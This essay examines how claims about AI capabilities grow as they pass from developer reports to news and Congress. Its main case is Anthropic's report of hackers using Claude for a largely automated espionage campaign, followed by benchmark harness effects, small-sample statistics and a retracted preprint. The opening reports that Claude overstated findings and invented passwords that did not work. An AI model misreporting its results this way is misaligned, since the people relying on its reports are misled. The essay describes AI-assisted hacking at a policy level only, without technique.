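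The report also included caveats. Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic could see only how they used Claude, not any other models they might have used.

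### From the blog post to Congress

The first changes appeared in Anthropic's own blog post. The AI's share became 80 to 90% "of the campaign", and Claude now only "occasionally" hallucinated passwords. The post also gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower.

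The correction reached only some readers. Fortune (2025) gave the right speed on 14 November and included the caveat about full autonomy. SC Media printed the wrong speed, as did Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, more than a month later. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee used the withdrawn figure to argue that the real problem was the ratio between the speed of attack and the speed of detection. He also wrote that people had stepped in only four to six times in the entire campaign, but Anthropic's estimate was four to six decision points "per hacking campaign", and the group ran several campaigns at once.

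Sceptical coverage had errors too. CyberScoop's article stressed how much the hackers had done themselves, but it began by saying they had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations". Anthropic had claimed about 30 attempts and a handful of successes.

The first letter from Congress was more accurate than most of this. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen on the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. They wrote that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical workload" and that people had intervened mainly at strategic decision points (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). They included the caveat about invented results, but wrote "instances" where Anthropic's report had "frequently". The letter summarized the report fairly, and apart from one *Wall Street Journal* article, its footnotes all appear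 to lead back to that report.

The committee's press release of the same day was much less careful than the letter. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) reasonably called the operation "partially autonomous", but the text described "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company", as if the hackers had broken into Anthropic. The staff who wrote it presumably had the letter in front of them, and more people probably read the press release than the letter. News headlines were even shorter, and the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) left out how much of the attack the AI had done.

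Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 2 December. In the letter, released by Senator Hassan's office (2025), they said the AI had executed "80 to 90 percent of the operation without any human involvement". Read charitably, "without any human involvement" describes only the automated share, but someone who had not seen Anthropic's report would be unlikely to guess that people had approved every major step. The senators also left out the invented results. They quoted Anthropic's line about the "first documented case" of such an attack without the words "what we believe is", and their footnotes drop the word "reported" from the report's title.

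Shortening a 13-page report into a two-page letter probably explains most of this. The senators asked good questions, and none depended on the 80 to 90% figure. They asked when Anthropic had told the government, whether the group had targeted US agencies, and whether Cairncross knew of similar cases. They did not ask what evidence supported the figure.

### The hearing of 17 December

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified for the company. The official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains his written and spoken statements. In writing, he listed three "critical limitations": the model often made things up, it needed a person's approval at several points, and it produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. He mentioned none of them in his five-minute spoken statement, though he did say only a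 handful of the attacks had succeeded. He acknowledged the lack of new techniques later, in answer to a question.

By then the same percentage had described several different things:

| Version | What the AI did 80 to 90% of | Human approval | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "tactical operations" | Described in detail | Overstated findings "frequently", fabricated data "occasionally" |
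| Anthropic, blog post | "the campaign" | Four to six decision points | "Occasionally" |
| House Committee on Homeland Security, letter | "the tactical workload" | Included | Included |
| Senator Hassan's office, letter | "the operation" | Left out | Left out |
| Graham, written statement | "campaign tasks" | Included | "Frequently" |
| Graham, spoken statement | Work "that previously required humans" | Left out, though he mentioned human direction | Left out |

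Graham's spoken version is arguably the boldest, because it compares the attack with how hackers worked before. Hackers had long used ordinary tools to automate much of what Claude did, such as scanning networks. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had written a month earlier that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which "could have been done with standard tooling".

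Members of Congress went further. Representative Josh Brecheen said the case showed that hackers could now run complex attacks "with little to no human interaction". Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack "against our country", and Representative Andy Ogles described it as an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Michael Coates, a security investor who also testified, wrote of "multiple targets across the United States", citing Anthropic's report. Anthropic had written only that the targets were in multiple countries, and Graham's statement referred to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the large technology companies targeted may well have been American, but the published evidence did not show this.

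Graham did correct one mistake by explaining at the start that nobody had broken into Anthropic. He had to repeat this when Representative Morgan Luttrell asked whether the attackers might still be hiding "inside the program". Nobody asked how Anthropic had measured the 80 to 90%.

At the hearing, Graham also used the incident to argue for limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, a policy the November report had not mentioned. He argued that the hackers used Claude because American models were the best available, partly because the US had restricted China's supply of chips. Since the hackers had to use an American system, he reasoned, Anthropic could catch them. If China got the chips, it could train models just as capable, and no American company would see the attacks coming. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Magaziner and Representative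 Shri Thanedar, both Democrats, attacked that decision during the hearing.

The last step is sound, because Anthropic can't monitor a Chinese company's model. The first step is a guess about the hackers' motives. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would more likely have built something in-house, and suggested that this group had wanted to be seen. Either way, the argument about chips would be about as strong if Claude had done half the work instead of 80 to 90% of it.

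### The missing technical indicators

Security companies that report on hackers usually publish "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organizations can search for on their own networks. Anthropic published none, and did not name the hacking tools or the victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that "there's nothing in the report" a defender could act on. The Stack quoted a similar complaint from a security specialist who writes as djnn, who said outsiders could verify very little of the report. The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which did include indicators. Volexity's report covered a group with suspected links to China that the firm believed was using language models.

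Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Graham later told Congress much the same. Some defenders did get the indicators, which partly answers Beaumont's criticism, but small organizations without such agreements did not. Anthropic never explained why the public should not have them. One possible reason is that hackers change their addresses when they learn that defenders know them, but this group already knew that Anthropic had closed its accounts.

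The indicators matter less to the capability claim than the critics implied. A list of addresses could help confirm that the break-ins happened and perhaps who was behind them, but it could not show whether a person or a model had typed the commands. Easterly asked for more useful evidence: the prompts, samples of the code, the failures, and how often people had to step in. Anthropic had all of this in its logs and could have shown them to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing anything that would help an attacker. Members of Congress were well placed to request that. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* noted that by the time they invited Amodei, experts were already asking for more detail and questioning how much the hackers had relied on human skill.

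### What research has measured about exaggeration

One case cannot show how often claims grow in this way. The best measurements come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. The researchers looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect based only on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animal studies.

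About 40% of the press releases exaggerated the advice, 33% the causal claims and 36% the relevance of animal studies to people. News stories usually followed the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For advice, the figures were 58% and 17%. Journalists added little exaggeration overall. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a later study of German medical news, cites the British team's rates for news stories as 36% for advice and 39% for causal claims, close to the rates for the press releases.

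The study was observational, so it does not prove that press releases cause bad reporting. Some findings may simply tempt everyone to exaggerate them. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) retested the pattern reported in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, using releases from 2014 and 2015, and found that the link between overstated releases and overstated news was still strong. It also found that overstated causal claims in press releases fell from 28% to 13% after the first study appeared. Publicity may have shamed press officers into being more careful, but the samples were small and the margins of error overlap, so the drop might also be chance.

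Exaggerating did not seem to win the universities more coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) then looked at releases from scientific journals and found little sign that caveats put journalists off, as is commonly believed. Other research cited in the German study found that when a press release mentioned harms or limitations, newspapers mentioned them more often too.

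Nobody appears to have made the same three-way comparison for AI announcements. The closest studies count who gets quoted. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) cites an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which journalists quoted company figures far more than anyone else, and no one from civil society was among the 25 most-quoted people and organizations. It also cites a finding that 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations came from commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. These figures do not measure whether the quoted claims were exaggerated, but if reporters rely that heavily on companies, errors in a company's announcement should spread easily.

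The wording of the first public summary probably matters a great deal here, as it did in the British result. Anthropic's blog post was the source of both the "campaign" wording and the wrong speed. The wrong speed kept circulating after the company withdrew it, so a correction the next day was already late.

It carries over less well in two other ways. The researchers could measure exaggeration because each press release had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. Anthropic's blog post was based on another Anthropic document, so comparing the two can show that a claim grew but not whether it was right to begin with. The researchers also didn't follow claims beyond the news, and some of the worst changes in the Anthropic case came after that. Congressional staff added the "attack against the U.S. company" themselves, even though they were working from an accurate letter. Better launch posts would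 give officials fewer errors to repeat but wouldn't reduce the errors officials introduce themselves.

### Selective citation

A policy document can also quote every source accurately and still mislead through selective citation, which means citing the evidence that favours a position and leaving out the rest. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang (2025) measured something close to this in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*. They traced the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and by think tanks on the left and right. Only about 5% of the papers were cited by both partisan sides.

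That number is strikingly low, but selective citation does not explain all of it. Many papers are cited in only one document, so they cannot have citations from both sides. Committees under different parties also choose different subjects. An author may never have seen the contrary paper, which is a different fault from hiding it.

The Anthropic report had a different problem, because both parties used it. Hassan and Ernst wrote their letter together, and the House hearing was mostly friendly, but members still used the incident selectively. Thanedar and Magaziner used it to argue against chip sales, Representative Bennie Thompson used it to criticize staff cuts at CISA, and Brecheen took it as a reason for agencies and companies to share information faster. When a company report opens with a dramatic figure and puts the caveats further in, all sides can find support in it and have little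 reason to dwell on its weak points.

### Two accounts of self-improvement from Google DeepMind

Sometimes one company supplies evidence for both sides of a debate, as Google DeepMind did in late 2026 on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, it reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

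In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported his remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while overall progress stays at the same speed, for instance because the remaining problems are getting harder. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a loose term, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant little more by it than AI writing code. Things may also have changed, since six weeks or so is a long time in this field. The two explanations are harder to reconcile if they refer to the same gains, because in October the lab had credited computing power and investment. The October report is better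 evidence about the rate of progress because it gives figures, although the company designed the index and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

The difference matters because Congress was discussing a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, and in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Both sides could now cite Google DeepMind correctly, supporters by quoting Kavukcuoglu to show that the danger had arrived and opponents by quoting the October report to show that there was nothing yet to ban.

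### Why developers overstate, and why they understate

The most obvious reason to overstate is to increase sales. Graham told Congress that Anthropic had supplied its models to many of the world's largest cybersecurity companies, and a report that hackers are using AI is a reason to buy AI for defence. The other witnesses had similar interests. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, predicted that Google's own tool for repairing software would be "the most significant security advancement in many years". Eddy Zervigon's company sells protection against quantum computers, and Coates invests in security start-ups. These interests don't make the witnesses' claims false, but nobody on the panel had the job of questioning them.

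At least one company security chief has oversold a model. In 2024, according to The Stack, Anthropic's Jason Clinton wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for "a broad, non-expert audience", a group that includes most legislators.

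The evidence on investment is weaker. AI developers need enormous sums, and Graham's written statement mentions in its third sentence that Anthropic had become the fourth most valuable private company in the world. Impressive claims very likely help to raise money, but this is an inference from motive. The health studies give a small reason to doubt it, since exaggeration there did not even bring more news coverage.

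The third reason is influence over rules. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to the November report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules or agencies meant to control it. LeCun believed that Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so he was not neutral either.

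Graham's requests to Congress only partly fit the accusation. He asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and help for defenders, none of which would ban open models. But he also asked for limits on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, many of whose models are open. That request served Anthropic's interests whether or not it was also good for national security. Critics often dismissed the company's warnings as marketing in the later dispute over Mythos, and the warnings were still described as "pure hype" in headlines in July 2026 (e.g. Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*).

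Birhane and colleagues tried to map capture more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms, from private meetings with regulators to speculative studies, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common were attempts to shape the debate and to get around existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a light touch. The catalogue is useful, and Graham's appeal to American leadership fits the third justification. The researchers say they did not try to measure how often capture succeeds, and the catalogue cannot be used to tell, because an article can describe a company's attempt to influence a rule that never changed.

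The reasons to understate get less attention, but there is good evidence for some of them. Disclosure can invite criticism and regulation. At the hearing, Magaziner thanked Anthropic for its report, then asked why it had taken about two weeks to notice the attack and what regulation was needed to guarantee adequate safeguards. A company's lawyers might conclude from this that it should publish less next time. The consequences were much more serious in June 2026, when Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos helped to bring on the export controls. After that, any developer describing a dangerous ability had to consider that the government might believe the description and restrict the model.

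Developers can also play down what their tests can show. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that OpenAI called methods for evaluating risk and capability "nascent" in its 2023 advice to the US government. Amodei used nearly the same word in 2024 about California's SB 1047, and gave it as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that this language steers governments towards voluntary commitments, with the companies as the technical authority. They do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Evaluation was immature in 2024, and the California working group, which did not sell models, said so too. But a company still benefits from treating its tests as good enough to justify a warning but not a law.

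A reader therefore can't tell from a developer's incentives whether a particular claim is overstated or understated. Google DeepMind had the same reason to play down self-improvement in both October and November, because the superintelligence bill was already before Congress. It gave the cautious account first and the bold one when a specific ban was under discussion. A company that feared regulation would be expected to do the opposite. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking about customers and rival labs, or he may have been giving his honest opinion in an interview.

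## Can outsiders repeat a lab's test, and what happens when a cited result fails?

Readers cannot tell from a developer's incentives whether its claim is sound, so the natural check is for someone else to rerun the test. Outsiders can only partly repeat the tests behind most capability claims. They may lack the model, the questions, the budget or a full description of the setup, and the model may change before they start. A claim is hard to refute when nobody can repeat its test, so a false one can stay in policy documents for a long time.

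### Models that outsiders cannot run

From April 2026, only Anthropic's partners and some government bodies could use Mythos Preview. An academic who doubted that it had produced 181 Firefox exploits could not repeat the test. Companies also announce results from models they have not released to anyone.

Tests of released models can also be hard to repeat, because developers alter the models and sometimes withdraw them. The public heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak only as the model went offline, and the version that returned had a classifier trained to block the technique. Independent researchers therefore had almost no chance to repeat Amazon's test. If someone tried today and failed, that would show that the classifier works rather than that Amazon was wrong.

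Even with access to the right model, an outsider needs detailed documentation to repeat a lab's test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to one of the main AI research conferences, lists what it would take to check several kinds of claim. To check a fairly simple test result, such as "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", an outsider would need the prompts, the exact model version, the protocol for judging answers and the scoring rubric. Developers typically withhold the prompts, omit the instructions they gave raters, and don't explain how they chose the pass mark.

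Tests behind broader claims are harder to repeat. According to the paper, companies that say a model poses "low risk to critical infrastructure" usually describe their method vaguely, use internal testers and allow no independent access. An outsider trying to repeat the evaluation would have to guess how it was done.

### Why testers keep their questions secret

Testers have good reason to hide their questions, since published ones can leak into a model's training data. The nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks reports top scores only on its semi-private and private questions, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This lowers the risk of such contamination and of overfitting, or tuning a system to one particular test.

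Keeping the questions secret means that nobody else can run them. This is easier to accept when the organization keeping the secret does not build the models and has published evidence about the questions. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two people solved each puzzle in the final set, so readers who have never seen the puzzles know that ordinary people can solve them. Secrecy is a bigger problem when the model's developer wrote the questions, ran the test and marked the answers.

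If a lab keeps its test questions secret, an outsider can write new ones of the same kind, but the result may be ambiguous. If a model scores 90% on the developer's questions and 70% on the outsider's, the first set may have leaked into its training data, or the second set may be harder. Giving both sets to people would help distinguish these explanations, at extra cost.

### One model, two scores

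The test setup causes the most confusion, because two testers can give the same model the same questions and still get very different scores. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), quotes ARC Prize's verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

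The setups differ in their "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the previous version of the model, describes two harnesses, standard and adapted. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

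| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, the newer model gained 7.6 points. Changing the harness raised that same model's score by almost 30 points, about four times as much. The choice of harness can therefore change which company's model ranks higher. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is well below OpenAI's 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra but well above the same model's 70.3%.

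ARC Prize handled this well. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, with a table covering every reasoning level it had tested. The introduction to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score without mentioning the setup. Although accurate, that was the sentence an official's assistant was most likely to copy.

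The developer has a case for the higher number. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. In one of them, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. With OpenAI's harness, which retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The Next Web's headline goes too far, because a harness can't solve a puzzle by itself, and a test that discards a model's reasoning may badly understate what customers can do with the model.

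Which score is better depends on the decision. An official comparing companies needs the same setup for all of them, since otherwise each company will tune its own. The highest score from any realistic setup is more relevant to judging whether a model is dangerous, because attackers will look for the settings that work best.

ARC Prize's standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, and its adapted run cost $19,000 despite scoring much better. A government agency can easily afford to repeat such a test once, but most university groups could not afford to do so several times for each new model. Outside sceptics cannot repeat the work behind larger claims, such as Project Glasswing's search for software flaws.

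### What three successes in ten attempts can show

When each attempt is expensive, testers make few of them. For example, Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% or 50% could easily have produced the same 30% result by luck.

A confidence interval shows how much room luck leaves. For small samples, the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works better than the simplest textbook formula, which would turn ten failures in ten attempts into certainty that the model can never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from centre − margin to centre + margin, where:

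centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, z² is 3.84 and the divisor is 1.384. The centre is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or 0.356. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384, or 0.248. The interval runs from about 11% to 60%. If testers used this method repeatedly, roughly 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

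| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |

A policymaker may conclude from three genuine successes that the model can do the task under those conditions, and that may be enough to act on. Even if the true success rate is 11%, the bottom of the range, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts without getting caught has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. The exact rate matters much more when a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

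Ten attempts are too few to show that the model succeeds 30% of the time, or that it is clearly better than a rival that succeeded in 1 of 10. Ten failures don't prove that a model is safe either, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 1 in 18 such tests.

The formula also accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that every attempt was independent and used the same model and setup. A hundred attempts would have narrowed the range to 22% to 40%, but they would still have tested the model only on the same undefended network.

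### How many published claims could anyone check?

Two papers at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, tried to measure how much of developers' published information an outsider could verify. The larger, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. Mahule collected them from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models, then rated each claim on a three-point scale based on OECD policy.

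Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims, which regulators have most reason to care about, were the weakest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The figures measure how well claims are documented, not whether they are true, because an unsubstantiated claim may be correct and a well-supported one may rest on faulty evidence. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, from developers of every size, so its model cards may not be typical of the long system cards that Anthropic or OpenAI publish, and the HELM reports are not developers' advertising.

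Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share, calculated by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and measuring how much the share varies between them. The Wilson formula gives almost exactly the same range for 157 claims out of 412, which suggests the calculation treated every claim as independent. But claims in the same document tend to share its strengths and faults, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The range also doesn't cover disagreement about the ratings, and another reader might well draw the line between "well supported" and the middle grade somewhere else.

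The smaller study looks at documents closer to the ones that reach governments. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. By this stricter standard, 21% were directly verifiable. The Wilson range is wide, about 13% to 33%, because the sample is small. Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept. The two studies' percentages come from different scales and shouldn't be averaged, but both studies found that readers had to take most claims at least partly on trust.

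### Claims that carry their own proof

A few claims avoid nearly all of these obstacles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a long list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, the task is to decide whether any set of answers satisfies them all. According to the hypothesis, the time this takes in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI found a method whose running time grows more slowly.

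OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Anyone can run the checker without access to the model, its prompts or its budget. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but that takes much less reading than the whole proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. After a week, the result therefore had better support than most benchmark scores ever get.

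Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A correct proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the model worked without human input, how many attempts failed, what they cost, or whether the model could do as well on another problem. The proof is still very strong evidence of the model's ability, because specialists had known about the question for some 25 years without finding the answer.

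A correct proof can still lead to a bad policy inference. The refutation does not show that AI can now break the encryption that protects bank transfers, though an official who heard about it might assume so. The theorem describes how running time grows as problems become very large, and a method can beat exponential growth and still be far too slow to use. The more famous question of P versus NP, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remains open.

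Most claims that worry governments cannot be checked the way a Lean proof can. A working exploit comes closest, since the software's maintainers can run it. But an exploit, like a proof, can only show that something is possible. If a developer says its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, or that its safeguards hold, no single file can prove it. Outsiders have to search for a counterexample, and if they find none, how convincing that is depends on how thoroughly they searched.

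### A study that nobody could repeat

The clearest example of a failed result in policy documents is a preprint that an MIT doctoral student in economics released in late 2024. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US company that had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool that suggests recipes for new materials. The company had supposedly assigned teams at random to three waves, starting in May 2022, so that scientists who had the tool could be compared with those still waiting for it.

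The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. It also reported that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists, while the bottom third gained very little.

No reader could check any of this, because the preprint did not name the company and the data were private. The preprint looked respectable because Toner-Rodgers thanked Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, and listed a National Science Foundation fellowship and an MIT ethics approval number. These details showed that the author belonged to a serious institution, but not that anyone had inspected the data.

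The preprint quickly became well known. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that a witness cited the preprint in testimony to Congress in November 2024, the same month Toner-Rodgers presented it at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar. *Nature* highlighted it weeks later.

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, was among those who doubted it. The tool seemed too good for its supposed date. Elkan knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and thought a company with such valuable software would boast about it. He emailed Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025, and MIT began a confidential review in early February. Corning had meanwhile complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com, and the agency found that Toner-Rodgers had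 apparently registered it.

MIT announced the outcome on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), which states that the university "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn, explaining that normally only an author could request this and the author had not. ArXiv withdrew it later that month.

MIT has not published the details of its review, citing student privacy. According to Dugan and Lahart, Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real but that he had faked the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M both denied having run the experiment or shared data with him. Whatever happened, neither the study nor its collapse is evidence about whether AI speeds up materials research.

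### Who could have noticed

A few people exposed the preprint by reading it closely and considering whether it could be true, rather than by repeating the study. After MIT's statement, a materials scientist listed the warning signs in The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*. Hardly any company employs a thousand people in materials discovery, and fewer still spread them across metals, polymers and biomaterials. Nearly all the results in the preprint were clean and statistically significant. The preprint also claimed to compare the structures of very different kinds of material using a technique that specialists find difficult, but gave few details.

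This looks easier in hindsight than it was. The same writer had seen the news coverage months earlier, found the result unsurprising, and not opened the paper. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a physicist who works on computational materials admitted to reading the paper and taking its findings at face value.

Other readers had doubts but kept them private. The Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* (2025) is by someone who had publicly questioned the preprint months earlier, partly because a first-year student would hardly have had time to classify 3,000 sets of lab notes by hand. People told this writer that even asking was a breach of etiquette. Officials outside the field had no access to the private doubts, and the published record looked unanimous.

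Peer review might not have caught the problem either. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal in the field. The BS Detector argues that it could well have passed, since the weakest parts were about materials science and the reviewers would probably have been economists. This is a reasonable guess, because reviewers seldom ask for raw data and these data were supposedly confidential. Calling the company would have been a better way to test the paper than examining the manuscript.

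### The official documents that cited it

Two public institutions relied on the preprint after MIT had begun its review. They could not have known about the review because it was confidential.

On 27 March 2025, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, published a short briefing titled *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. It summarized three studies, including Toner-Rodgers's, and presented the 44% gain as a plain finding without mentioning that the paper was a preprint. It also contrasted the paper with the other two studies, which had found that AI helped less experienced workers most, whereas Toner-Rodgers had found the opposite.

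The Congressional Research Service corrected the briefing within days of MIT's statement, after the error had circulated for about seven weeks. The new version is dated 16 May, the day of the statement, though its file is time-stamped 20 May. It omits the paper and ends with a note that names it and quotes MIT's warning not to rely on it.

The original briefing said that the differences between the studies "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect most. The corrected version keeps that phrase, although the two remaining studies agree with each other. The conclusion may be true, but the correction removed the evidence that the briefing had given for it.

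The president of the European Central Bank cited the preprint in a speech five days after the original briefing (Lagarde, 2025, *The transformative power of AI*). She cited it in a footnote, alongside a study of entrepreneurs and one of investing, to support the claim that AI helps high performers most on complex tasks. She did not repeat the 44% figure. Lagarde then said that inequality in the labour market was likely to increase.

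As of August 2026, Lagarde's speech was still on the bank's website with the footnote unchanged and no correction. A central bank has some reason not to rewrite a speech, since it is a record of what someone said, but it could add a note under the footnote, as the Congressional Research Service did at the end of its briefing. The claim would still have support, because the speech cites two other studies for it, but readers who don't look up the third won't learn that MIT has disowned it.

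## Should policymakers act before a claim has been checked?

The Congressional Research Service needed only a few days to take a bad study out of its briefing. A government that has banned a product because of a false claim has much more to undo, while one that waits for proof may act too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" and deliberately recommends no policy for resolving it. Others have taken sides, and the argument grew heated in late 2024, around Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in California. The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

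### The case for waiting

An unfounded rule can do damage even before it is adopted. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research showing that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

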